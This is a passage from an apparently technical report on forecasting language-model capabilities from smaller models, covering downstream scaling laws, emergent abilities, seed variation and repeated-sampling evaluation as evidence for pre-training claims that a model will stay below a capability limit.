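It is less clear how far this applies to a whole benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the fluctuations don't cancel out in an average, because a shift of probability between two wrong answers changes the score only if one of them was close to beating the correct answer. But the total score can still change smoothly if the number of questions lost to a strong wrong answer changes gradually with scale. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 suggests that this does happen. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI extrapolated the average log success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models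 with a thousandth of the compute, and the average followed a smooth trend even though models sometimes got worse at individual problems as they grew. This is evidence from only one benchmark, and a smooth loss does not guarantee a smooth trend on another.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest also predicting the probability of every wrong answer to every question. The probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can differ by several orders of magnitude. The researchers leave open whether anyone can extrapolate the wrong-answer probabilities accurately.

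### How many tasks follow a smooth trend

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed data from an earlier study that had reported successful downstream scaling laws, and sorted its 46 tasks by the shape of the trend. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably, with scores close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, as the loss improved, the score fell, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

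That count depends partly on which trends one accepts as predictable. Lourie and colleagues group S-shaped trends with the irregular ones because they are hard to extrapolate, although the S-shaped formula from two-step prediction might fit some of them well once the results are known. Their classification seems right for judging a limit, because a curve that fits only after the rise has happened can't support a claim made in advance.

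They also found that trends depend on details that a developer might not think to report. To compare models with different training data, a researcher has to measure their losses on a common text, and the choice of text can change the conclusion. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, models trained on two public text collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same line when the common text was C4. When it was computer code, the C4 models appeared much better for a given loss. On CoQA, which tests answering questions about a passage, the RedPajama models appeared better when the common text was C4 and worse when it was code.

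The format of the test also affects how scores change with loss. Two research projects tested their models on ten of the same tasks and found different trends on three of them. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the other, which used more answer choices per question. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one project because its models covered too narrow a range of losses to show one.

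A developer could try several validation texts and test formats and submit the fit that predicts the lowest score. A reviewer can prevent this by having the developer register the text, the format and the formula before training the small models.

Lourie and colleagues caution that their data came from two existing projects, which may share biases they didn't notice. They describe downstream scaling laws as unreliable "under current practice" and compare them to neural networks, which were notoriously difficult to train until people learned how. They ask investigators to check that a trend exists in their own setting.

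### Fitting the score directly to compute

Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, replied to these doubts with a method that leaves out the loss altogether. They first correct the accuracy for guessing:

Q = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

They then fit a power law to its logarithm:

−ln Q = A / C^α

The inputs are the small models' compute C and accuracy, and the output is the accuracy at a larger C. Suppose that models with 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP score 47.5% and 58.8% on a four-choice test. Correcting for guessing gives Q values of 30% and 45%, so −ln Q is 1.20 and 0.80. Ten times more compute multiplied −ln Q by about 0.66, so at 10²³ FLOP it should be 0.53. That gives a Q of 59% and a predicted score of 69%.

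They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and fitted the formula to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. For models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute, the average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points. The error was 0.7 points on ARC Challenge and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. A more flexible formula, which allows the trend to bend once, had an average error of 2.5 points.

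In a separate comparison, the direct law's average error was 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for the two versions of the two-step method. Krajewski and colleagues think a small error in the first step becomes a larger one in the second. On ARC Challenge, the S-shaped version fit the small models better than the flexible direct formula did, but still predicted the large ones badly. A good fit to the small models is therefore no more reliable for predicting scores than for predicting losses.

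Two extensions of the law could matter to a claim made before training. One treats parameters and training tokens separately, as the Chinchilla formula does for loss, and had an average error of 1.8 points on the held-out runs. The other predicts how often a model solves a programming problem within k attempts, and had an average error of 2.8 points. A claim that allows an attacker many tries would need this second kind of forecast.

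These results show that downstream prediction can work, but they contradict Lourie and colleagues less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues used one recipe, one test format and well-known benchmarks, and they excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance as too noisy. They acknowledge that extrapolation becomes reliable only beyond an amount of compute that varies by task, and that fits below it can be brittle. They list other limitations: they tested no mixture-of-experts models and nothing after pretraining, and they report average errors without prediction intervals. Their largest model used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 250 times less than the 10²⁵ FLOP above which ControlAI would require a licence.

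Other direct fits have missed by much more. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) models the score as the product of a term for training compute and a term for prompt length, since a longer prompt can contain more worked examples. The model was fitted to twelve versions of two Llama 2 models, whose compute differed only by a factor of two, and then used to predict the scores of five other models. For Llama-2-70B, a larger member of the same family with about five times the compute of the largest fitted model, the errors were at most 3.1 points. For Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the prediction was 26 points too low on common-sense questions. Gemma-2-2B had used less compute than any model in the fit, so extrapolating to higher compute cannot explain this miss. Models from another developer follow a different curve, and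 compute alone is not enough to identify it.

In 9 of their 15 predictions, the real score was higher than the forecast, which is the dangerous direction. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports another underestimate. The largest model in Marin's Delphi ladder, trained with 10²³ FLOP, solved 25.9% of the GSM8K problems. A standard fit to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP predicted a score 13 points lower, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. Even with data from models trained with up to a tenth of its compute, the developer would have expected about half the model's actual score. Most of the small models had scored close to zero, and predicting abilities that small models do not show requires separate methods.

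### Forecasts that use the first part of a run

A researcher can also replace the fixed formula with a program that learns trends from past training runs. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, on the records of 144 public training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks at many points during training. For a run that is under way, NeuNeu takes in the scores so far, the amounts of compute between them, and the probabilities that the unfinished model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It then predicts the score at a chosen later point, with a range around it.

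Hu and colleagues gave NeuNeu the first 20% of each training run in a set it had not seen and had it predict the task scores over the remaining 80%. Its mean absolute error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves fitted to each task. The S-curves had an advantage, because they were given the model's true later loss and only had to convert it into a score. Many of the test runs resembled NeuNeu's training runs, but some did not, including runs of models with up to 12 billion parameters, when NeuNeu had trained on none larger than 1 billion. The S-curves' errors were about four times as large on the less familiar models as on repeats of familiar runs, even though they were given the true loss.

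Two models can have the same average loss but very different errors on individual tokens. Hu and colleagues designed NeuNeu to use these token-level differences, but using them accounted for only about 10% of its improvement over the S-curves. The rest came from replacing the formula with a network that takes the history of scores as input.

NeuNeu cannot support a claim made before training, because it needs data from the first fifth of the run, and in this test it predicts at most a factor of five ahead in compute. It could help decide whether a run may continue. Hu and colleagues also checked its prediction ranges, which few others in this field have done, and found that the range meant to contain 80% of the later scores contained 77.6%. That is a good result for planning a training run. But a developer that promises at most a 2% chance of exceeding a limit needs to know about much rarer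 errors, and the score should exceed even NeuNeu's highest predicted value 10% of the time.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, have the model read an expert's worked solution and measure how closely its predictions follow the solution at each token, rather than using a benchmark score, which records only whether the model reached the right answer. The expert may be a person or a stronger AI model. A model that could never solve the problem may still assign a high probability to the expert's next step after reading the earlier ones.

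For each token t of the solution they compute a measure mₜ, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's five most likely ones, and a weight wₜ, which may be larger for rare tokens or for tokens where the model is unsure. The proxy metric is the weighted average

Φ = Σ wₜmₜ / Σ wₜ

with the sign chosen so that higher is better. Ten measures and eight weightings give 80 proxies. The forecaster picks the one that extrapolates best within the early data, and then fits a curve from that proxy to the benchmark score.

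They tried this on the saved checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an openly documented model with 7 billion parameters. From checkpoints in the first 80,000 training steps, they predicted the scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. Over ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the proxy's average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on the loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. The errors varied widely between benchmarks. On HellaSwag, the proxy's error was 0.3 points and the loss curve's was 9.4, but on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the proxy's error was 6.9 points and the compute curve's was almost zero. A developer would not know beforehand whether the proxy would predict a given benchmark well.

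The 18-fold test mainly checks the curve that converts the proxy into a score. A forecast also has to predict the proxy itself. Patel and colleagues tested that over about a fourfold increase in compute, with errors of around 3% of the proxy's range. Both tests were done within single training runs of one model design. They note that nobody has shown the same regularity across models of different sizes, which a claim made before training would need, or on tasks where a model acts over many steps.

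Proxies do better at choosing between options. Patel and colleagues used models with as few as 4 million parameters to rank 25 training datasets by how well a 1-billion-parameter model would perform after training on each. They ordered more than 85% of the pairs of datasets correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. But a developer who knows which of two datasets will produce the better model may still not know whether either model will cross a threshold.

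### What equal loss implies

The loss can still support a useful inference if the training data stay the same. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) introduced a way to predict a model's loss on one kind of text from its loss on another. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used it to find out what determines the relation between the loss on general text and the loss on the correct answers of a benchmark. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints and fitted the formula

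L_test = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where the two E terms are the irreducible losses and K and κ set the shape of the curve. They then changed one part of the recipe at a time to see whether the models moved to a different curve.

Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, while changing the number of parameters, the context length (how much text the model processes at once) or the optimiser settings had little or no effect. Replacing Llama's transformer design with Mamba, which processes text quite differently, made only a slight difference. The researchers conclude that two models trained on the same data to the same loss will perform about equally on downstream tests, even if they were built differently.

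"Perform" here refers only to task loss, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured as a stand-in for ability. One of their Mamba models never rose above chance on ARC Challenge, yet the formula described its task loss there just as well as on tests it could pass. The curve always slopes the same way, so among models trained on the same data, the one with the lower loss on general text will also have the lower task loss. You can't tell from the curve whether a model with a given task loss will fail every question or pass most of them, and as the plant example shows, a model can lose a point even when its task loss improves.

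Equal loss can still be useful evidence when a developer has already tested a comparable model. Suppose a company has trained a model, tested it thoroughly and found that it cannot carry out an intrusion. If a new model will use the same data and its loss is forecast to be no lower, the company can argue that pretraining will not give the new model the ability either. This argument needs no curve relating loss to score, so it avoids most of the errors described above. Its strength depends on how closely equal loss corresponds to equal ability. Lourie and colleagues cite several studies in which models of different sizes with the same loss tended to get the same scores, but they call the relationship far from absolute. The argument also cannot be made for the models that worry regulators most, those with a lower loss than any before them, because there is no comparable model to test.

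The argument also fails when models are trained on different data. Patel and colleagues compared 18 models from six families on hard reasoning tests, and found that the models' ranking by loss on a sample of web text agreed only weakly with their ranking by score (a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement). In the experiments at Apple, models trained only on C4 improved on general questions along the usual smooth curves but stayed at chance level on code and mathematics. This is some evidence for Miotti's suggestion that a developer can limit a model by leaving a subject out of its training data. However, the largest of those models used 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and chance-level scores in small models are weak evidence about a model with a thousand times more compute.

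## Abilities that small models do not show

If every small model in a developer's ladder scores zero on the intrusion exercises, the developer has no trend to extend but must still judge whether a model with a thousand times more compute will also score zero. An emergent ability is one that is near zero or chance in smaller models and appears in larger ones. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such abilities arrive suddenly or only seem to because of how people measure them, and *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested in 2026. For an advance bound claim, the dispute is about how strongly the small models' zero scores support the bound.

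### The first reported jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects examples from published tests of GPT-3, PaLM and other model families. In these examples, the score stays at chance level as training compute grows, sometimes over several orders of magnitude, and then rises well above chance. The table lists five of the examples and the scale at which each ability appeared.

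| Task | Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting numbers of four or five digits | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
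| Word in Context, judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The same ability may appear at different scales in different developers' models. Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³ FLOP of training compute to do arithmetic that GPT-3 could do with about 2 × 10²². On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA, both larger and trained with more compute, did not. Wei and colleagues suspected that PaLM did better because of better training data and some differences in design. So a developer can't rule out an ability just by using less compute than someone else's models needed to acquire it.

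Results on the Word in Context benchmark show how a failed test can mislead experts. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size when its prompt contained one worked example. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model of about the same size with a different design. PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute. The explanation from GPT-3's developers was wrong, but it was the kind of plausible technical reason that might appear in a safety case.

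Some techniques for using a model can also help only above a certain scale. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering beat ordinary prompting only for models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. In one study, fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion, though other researchers soon got it to work at 11 billion. A developer that drops elicitation methods because they don't help its small models may therefore drop the one that would work best on its large model.

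Wei and colleagues had no firm explanation for the jumps, but they found that on six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still flat. These models were making progress that the scores did not measure. However, the researchers could not use the loss to predict at what scale a score would start to rise.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a model's average loss on each token of the correct answer is ℓ. Its probability of getting a typical token right is then p = e^(−ℓ). If the answer is n tokens long and the evaluator gives a point only when every token is right, the expected score is about

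pⁿ = e^(−nℓ)

The formula treats mistakes on different tokens as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

| Chance of getting one token right | 5-token answer fully right | 50-token answer fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |

If four models of increasing size attempt a task with a 50-token answer, the first two could seem unable to produce it while the last produces it more often than not, even though the chance of getting a single token right rises steadily from each model to the next.

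Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only fully correct answers earned credit, the ability to produce longer answers seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens that had to be inserted, deleted or changed to correct them, the improvement was smooth. They also added test questions to catch rare successes and found that even the smallest models scored above chance.

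"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also traces sudden jumps in ability to the scoring rule on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that produced many of the claimed cases. More than 92% of the claims there relied on one of two rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives a point only if the model rates the correct multiple-choice option as the most probable. For LaMDA, the jumps examined disappeared when the multiple-choice rule was replaced with the Brier score, which measures how close the model's probabilities are to the correct answer. The researchers also produced a jump by changing the scoring rule for small networks that reconstruct images. These networks improve smoothly with size, but if they get credit only when their error is below a cutoff, the ability seems to appear suddenly.

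Rylan Schaeffer, the lead author, told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the result might end the concern about unpredictable abilities in larger models. But in the study, he and his colleagues write that large models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists also thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

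The result is less useful for showing that a model will stay below a limit than it first seems, because many harms are themselves all-or-nothing. An intruder who completes 49 of the 50 steps of a break-in has not broken in. Giving partial credit would produce a smoother curve, but the developer's claim is about the whole break-in. If the steps are independent, a system that gets each step right 96.8% of the time succeeds 20% of the time. A developer that forecasts 96% per step would predict a success rate of 13%, but if the true figure is 97%, the rate will be 22%. The per-step forecast therefore has to be accurate to within a percentage point, and the assumption of independence has to be nearly right. A system that notices its mistakes and tries again will do better than the formula predicts.

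*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a binary score but improves steadily under a finer one. A reviewer of a claim that a model will stay below a limit can leave that question open. It matters more whether the developer measured the finer score before training the large model and knew how that score relates to the limit.

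### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024) found jumps in performance that remained under finer scoring. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on twelve tasks. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school maths problems in both languages), models of every size stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

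Du and colleagues express this with a threshold η:

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f(L) rises as the loss L falls. On the earlier invented loss curve, a threshold of 2.2 would lie at about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so a ladder that stopped at 10²³ would contain only models at chance level. This happened in the real experiment too. Du and colleagues trained 28 of their models on 500 billion tokens or fewer, and all 28 scored close to chance on the four tasks. Only the models trained for longer showed the abilities.

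They then replaced accuracy on the two exams with the probability of the correct answer, which can change gradually, and still found a threshold. Their result for the Brier score helps explain why Schaeffer and colleagues had seen jumps disappear. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true values (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. On a four-choice question, a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, while a model that puts 100% on a random option averages 1.5. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 by spreading its guesses evenly, without learning anything about the subject. Before the threshold, the Brier scores improved steadily but were no better than those of an even guess. A developer who fitted a smooth curve to them could not have predicted from it when the model would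 start to know the answers.

This evidence has two weak points. First, Du and colleagues tried the gradual measures only on the exams and scored the maths problems by exact match, so the pⁿ arithmetic might explain the jump in maths. Second, part of a jump on an exam such as MMLU comes from models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions at all. To that extent, the threshold marks where the test starts to measure knowledge, and models below it may already have some of that knowledge. A developer that took chance-level scores as proof that its small models lacked the knowledge would then underestimate them as well as its large one.

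Even if the thresholds are real, developers can't find the threshold η by testing models that have not reached it. They also can't apply the figure of 2.2 to models trained on different text or with a different tokenizer. Du and colleagues add that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales, but a developer would have to show that there are none, which their method can't do.

### A bend beyond the data

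The most general reason for doubting zeros comes from *broken* scaling laws, which allow a trend to change slope. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), by Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, proposes the formula

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) × Π (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

where y is a loss or error and x is a measure of scale such as compute. Without the product Π, this is an ordinary power law with a floor at a. Each factor in the product adds one bend, or "break", at the scale dᵢ. There the slope changes by cᵢ, abruptly if fᵢ is small and gradually if it is large.

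When x is far below dᵢ, the i-th factor is almost exactly 1. Suppose a developer has data up to 10²³ FLOP, and the true curve has a sharp bend at 10²⁵ (with c₁ = 0.3 and f₁ = 0.2). At 10²³, the bend changes the loss above the floor by less than one part in ten billion, which no experiment could detect. At 10²⁶, the bend halves the loss above the floor, which is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute on the invented loss curve. Curves with and without the bend fit the developer's data equally well, so no statistical method can tell which is right. A gradual bend at the same place (f₁ = 2) would change the loss above the floor by about 6% at 10²³, and a careful fit might detect it.

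*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* reports that a few breaks are usually enough to describe a whole trend, but a developer that has only the first, flat part still doesn't know where the next break is. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that many real curves start flat and only gradually begin to follow a power law, a shape that the simplest formulas cannot produce. A developer that fits a simple power law to flat scores is therefore assuming that no rise is coming. The paper adds that most fitting methods return a single curve with no uncertainty range.

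Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some abilities might really appear suddenly, while others only seem to because of the metric. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a case that does not depend on the metric. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, processes text through a stack of layers and can't solve a certain retrieval problem if it has too few.

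If a task requires a minimum number of layers, that minimum could in principle be evidence that a model with fewer layers will stay below a limit, because a developer can count layers before training. But the minimum applies only to a single pass through the model, and a model that writes down intermediate results and reads them back gets extra steps. Also, nobody has shown how many layers a model needs to break into a computer network.

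### Training the same model hundreds of times

Chance also affects whether a model acquires an ability. A number called the seed determines a training run's random starting parameters and the random order of its data. Scaling studies usually train one model at each size, so they can't show how much the seed matters. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for every size. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some models able to add the longer numbers and others mostly failing, although all had the same data and settings. Depending on which seeds the researchers picked, a plot of performance against model size could show a sudden jump or a nearly straight line.

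As the models grew, the share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. The most common score jumped at the size where the cluster of successful runs became larger than the cluster of failed ones. The first successes appeared in much smaller models, but anyone who had trained only one model per size would probably have seen the jump and concluded that the ability needs a model of that size. Almost no runs succeeded below three layers, so there seems to be a minimum size well below the size at which most runs succeed.

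Zhao and colleagues also trained models to count, with 250 seeds per size. The average score first fell as model width increased, then rose again. The successful runs kept improving with width, but fewer runs succeeded over part of the range. A developer whose ladder shows an ability weakening with size shouldn't assume the trend will continue.

To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had produced the two clusters, the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure. They took the largest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over all the answers. The results still formed two clusters.

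Training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing language model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, repeating the process 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most models scored near zero. With 10%, one cluster of models stayed near zero and another scored 25% (chance level) or higher. With more than 20%, every model scored at about chance level or better. A version of Qwen with three times as many parameters consistently did so with the 10% mixture.

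The clusters also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers, where a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). This answer loss also separated groups of weak models that had looked the same in accuracy. The ordinary training losses, however, formed one smooth cluster, so models with nearly the same training loss had ended up with different abilities. This weakens the argument that a new model will lack an ability because an older model with the same data and an equal loss lacks it, since the older model may have been an unlucky run.

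In another experiment, 80 small models per setting learned to turn statements into questions. The training questions were consistent with two rules: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the main one. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model that learned the first rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Most six-layer models learned the correct rule, moving the main auxiliary, and scored 100% on such sentences, but a few learned the wrong one and scored 0%. The three-layer models mostly scored around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently.

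These experiments differ greatly from a frontier training run. The addition models were tiny and learned only one task. The Qwen models had already been through normal pretraining, so replacing two layers tests whether they can recover an ability. Much of the difference between the clusters came from whether a model answered in the required format. The larger models also succeeded more consistently, so very large models may vary less on abilities this simple. But a bound claim concerns abilities near the edge of what a model can do, where the experiments found the most variation, and no developer can afford hundreds of frontier runs to measure that variation.

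If the variation does carry over, a ladder with one model per size can easily miss an ability. Suppose the chance that a run acquires it is 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% at four small sizes and 60% at the planned size. Then there is about an 83% chance that all four small models lack it. The prediction errors would also be far from normally distributed. A planned model might have a 70% chance of solving about 5 of the 100 intrusion exercises and a 30% chance of solving about 80. Hardly any run would score near the average of 27.5, and an upper limit with a 2% chance of being exceeded would have to be above 80.

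### What changes inside the model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when abilities appear during training. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and 154 saved checkpoints from each run. The tasks included continuing a repeated sequence of numbers and completing a sentence with the correct one of two names mentioned earlier. Some of the smallest models never learned the number task, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned earlier on average, but the timing varied between seeds.

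When an ability did appear, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, usually 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000. Since a probability can change gradually, all-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens it uses when predicting the next one. A model has many attention "heads", each with its own pattern of weights over the earlier tokens. For the number task, one head had to learn to attend to the previous token and another to find the matching place in the first copy of the sequence. Before the jump, both heads spread their attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens. To test whether the patterns caused the ability, the researchers took the last checkpoint before the jump and replaced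 the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with those from the first checkpoint after it. This restored most of the missing performance, which suggests that the earlier checkpoint could already do the rest of the computation.

These attention patterns are hard to learn because they are sparse, meaning that the model has to find the few earlier tokens that matter. In artificial tasks with a known correct pattern, lengthening the input could keep models from making any progress in 10,000 steps on a task they otherwise learned easily. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the correct pattern, models began to learn almost at once. A score of zero may therefore mean only that the model hasn't found the pattern yet. A better training method could help the model find it without more compute, and a forecast based on compute would not account for that.

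Sudden learning of this kind is compatible with a smooth training loss. Michaud and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly, and that the loss averages over so many of them that the individual jumps are not visible. For the same reason, scores might rise smoothly on a benchmark that needs many skills but might not on one that needs only a few. Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested a single example per task, because performance on different examples of the same task jumped at different times. Their models all had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were elementary, so it is unclear whether an ability as complex as breaking into a network would also appear suddenly.

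If a developer pauses a training run ten times to test the unfinished model, an ability could still go from absent to fully present between two tests.

### Two curves that agree on the small models

A developer can be unable to support a limit even if nothing sudden happens at all. Take the invented loss curve again, and suppose that the success rate on the intrusion exercises follows a perfectly smooth S-curve:

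success = 1 / (1 + e^(20(L − L₀)))

L₀ is the loss at which a model succeeds half the time. The developer claims that a model it plans to train with 10²⁶ FLOP will succeed less than 20% of the time. The developer has forecast the model's loss exactly, but doesn't know whether L₀ is 1.95 or 1.80.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Success if L₀ = 1.95 | Success if L₀ = 1.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 2.30 | 0.09% | 0.004% |
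| 10²⁴ | 2.13 | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| 10²⁵ | 2.00 | 26% | 1.7% |
| 10²⁶ | 1.91 | 68% | 9% |

The claim is true if L₀ is 1.80 but badly wrong if it is 1.95. Suppose the developer trained its largest small model with 10²³ FLOP and runs 500 trials on it. The chance that every trial fails is 98% if L₀ is 1.80 and 64% if it is 1.95. If they all fail, a graph of the results would show a flat line at zero, but a reviewer who had thought the two values equally likely should think 1.80 only about 60% likely.

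According to Schaeffer and colleagues, there is a trend beneath the scores of zero, and the developer could use that trend if it can measure it. The claim holds if the success rate at 10²³ FLOP is below about one in 9,400. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 28,000 trials without a success. Partial credit, or another method of detecting weak signals, might reveal the trend with fewer trials.

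The developer also has to know how the trend relates to the limit. The calculation assumed that the S-curve has a steepness of 20. If the steepness is 30, a success rate of one in 9,400 at 10²³ FLOP rises to 92% at 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer can't determine the steepness from a single model size, so it needs measurable success rates at several sizes, or a tested reason to expect a particular curve.

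If Du and colleagues are right about thresholds, or if the trend has a sharp bend, better measurement at 10²³ FLOP won't help, because the small models show no sign of the later ability. The developer would have to test models much closer in compute to the planned one. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would take 1% of the planned compute, and in 500 trials it should succeed about 14 times if L₀ is 1.95 and about once if it is 1.80. That test would settle which of these two curves is right, but it would not rule out a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

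If the outcome also depends on the random seed, the developer has to include that variation in its stated probability of error. Even if a single model at 10²⁴ FLOP fails every trial, the planned model might acquire the ability because its seed is different. To claim at most a 2% chance of exceeding the limit, the developer would need evidence that no more than one run in 50 would acquire the ability. Small models could supply that evidence only if their success rates are measurable and change with scale in a way that someone has already checked on larger models.

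## Finding early signs of an ability before it appears

A developer whose small models all score zero can look for signs of the ability that are too weak for a normal test to show. It can have the models try the same exercise thousands of times, train them on the exercise itself, or watch for changes inside a model that come before the ability. Researchers have tried all three methods and made some accurate forecasts, but the best forecast predicted when an ability would appear using models with only about four times less compute. A developer working from a series of small models usually needs to predict the abilities of a model with 100 or 1,000 times more compute.

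### Trying until something works

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, proposed a method called PassUntil for measuring success rates that an ordinary test rounds down to zero. It works like this:

1. The model attempts one exercise again and again, with some randomness so that its answers differ.
2. A program checks each answer as soon as the model finishes it.
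3. The evaluator stops after r successes, usually one or two, and notes the number of attempts, K. The estimated success rate is r/K.
4. If the attempts reach a cap (10,000 for programming problems and 100,000 for the other tasks), the evaluator stops anyway.
5. After doing this for every exercise and every small model, the evaluator fits a curve relating success rate to model size and extends it to the planned model.

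The curve is

success rate = e^(−c/N^α)

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α come from the fit. Apart from the correction for guessing, it has the same shape as the direct law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to compute.

The number of attempts grows quickly as the success rate falls.

| True success rate | Average attempts until the first success | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success |
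|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | about 299,600 |

Making many attempts is affordable for short programs, but the invented cyber claim allowed $1,000 of computing time per attempt, so 100,000 attempts at a single exercise would cost $100 million. Stopping at the first success also tends to overestimate the success rate. If the true rate is 0.1%, 1/K, where K is the number of attempts made, averages about 0.7% because early successes produce very high estimates. Waiting for r successes, where r is at least two, and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias.

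Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 billion to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller models to predict the performance of the largest. They tested both series on HumanEval and one series also on reasoning about dates and naming films from emojis. Predictions from curves fitted to average success rates were off by 9% to 21% of the true value. The researchers then made a separate forecast for each problem, using the model's loss on the correct answer when successes were too rare to forecast from. The errors fell to 0.05%, 1.7% and 2.9% on three of the four comparisons but rose to 19% on naming films. Only the 0.05% error appears in the paper's abstract.

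These forecasts are impressive, but they extrapolate only a very short way. Based on the sizes and token counts in the paper, the 2.4-billion-parameter model took only about 2.5 times as much compute to train as the largest model used to fit the curve. It also solved at most 6% of the problems on any test, so the experiment didn't test whether the curve can predict a change from rare success to reliable success.

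The formula often failed on another set of eight tasks, in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples. On five of them, success rates increasingly outpaced the formula as the models grew, so a developer extrapolating from small models would underestimate how well its large model would do. On the other three, at least one of the two smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

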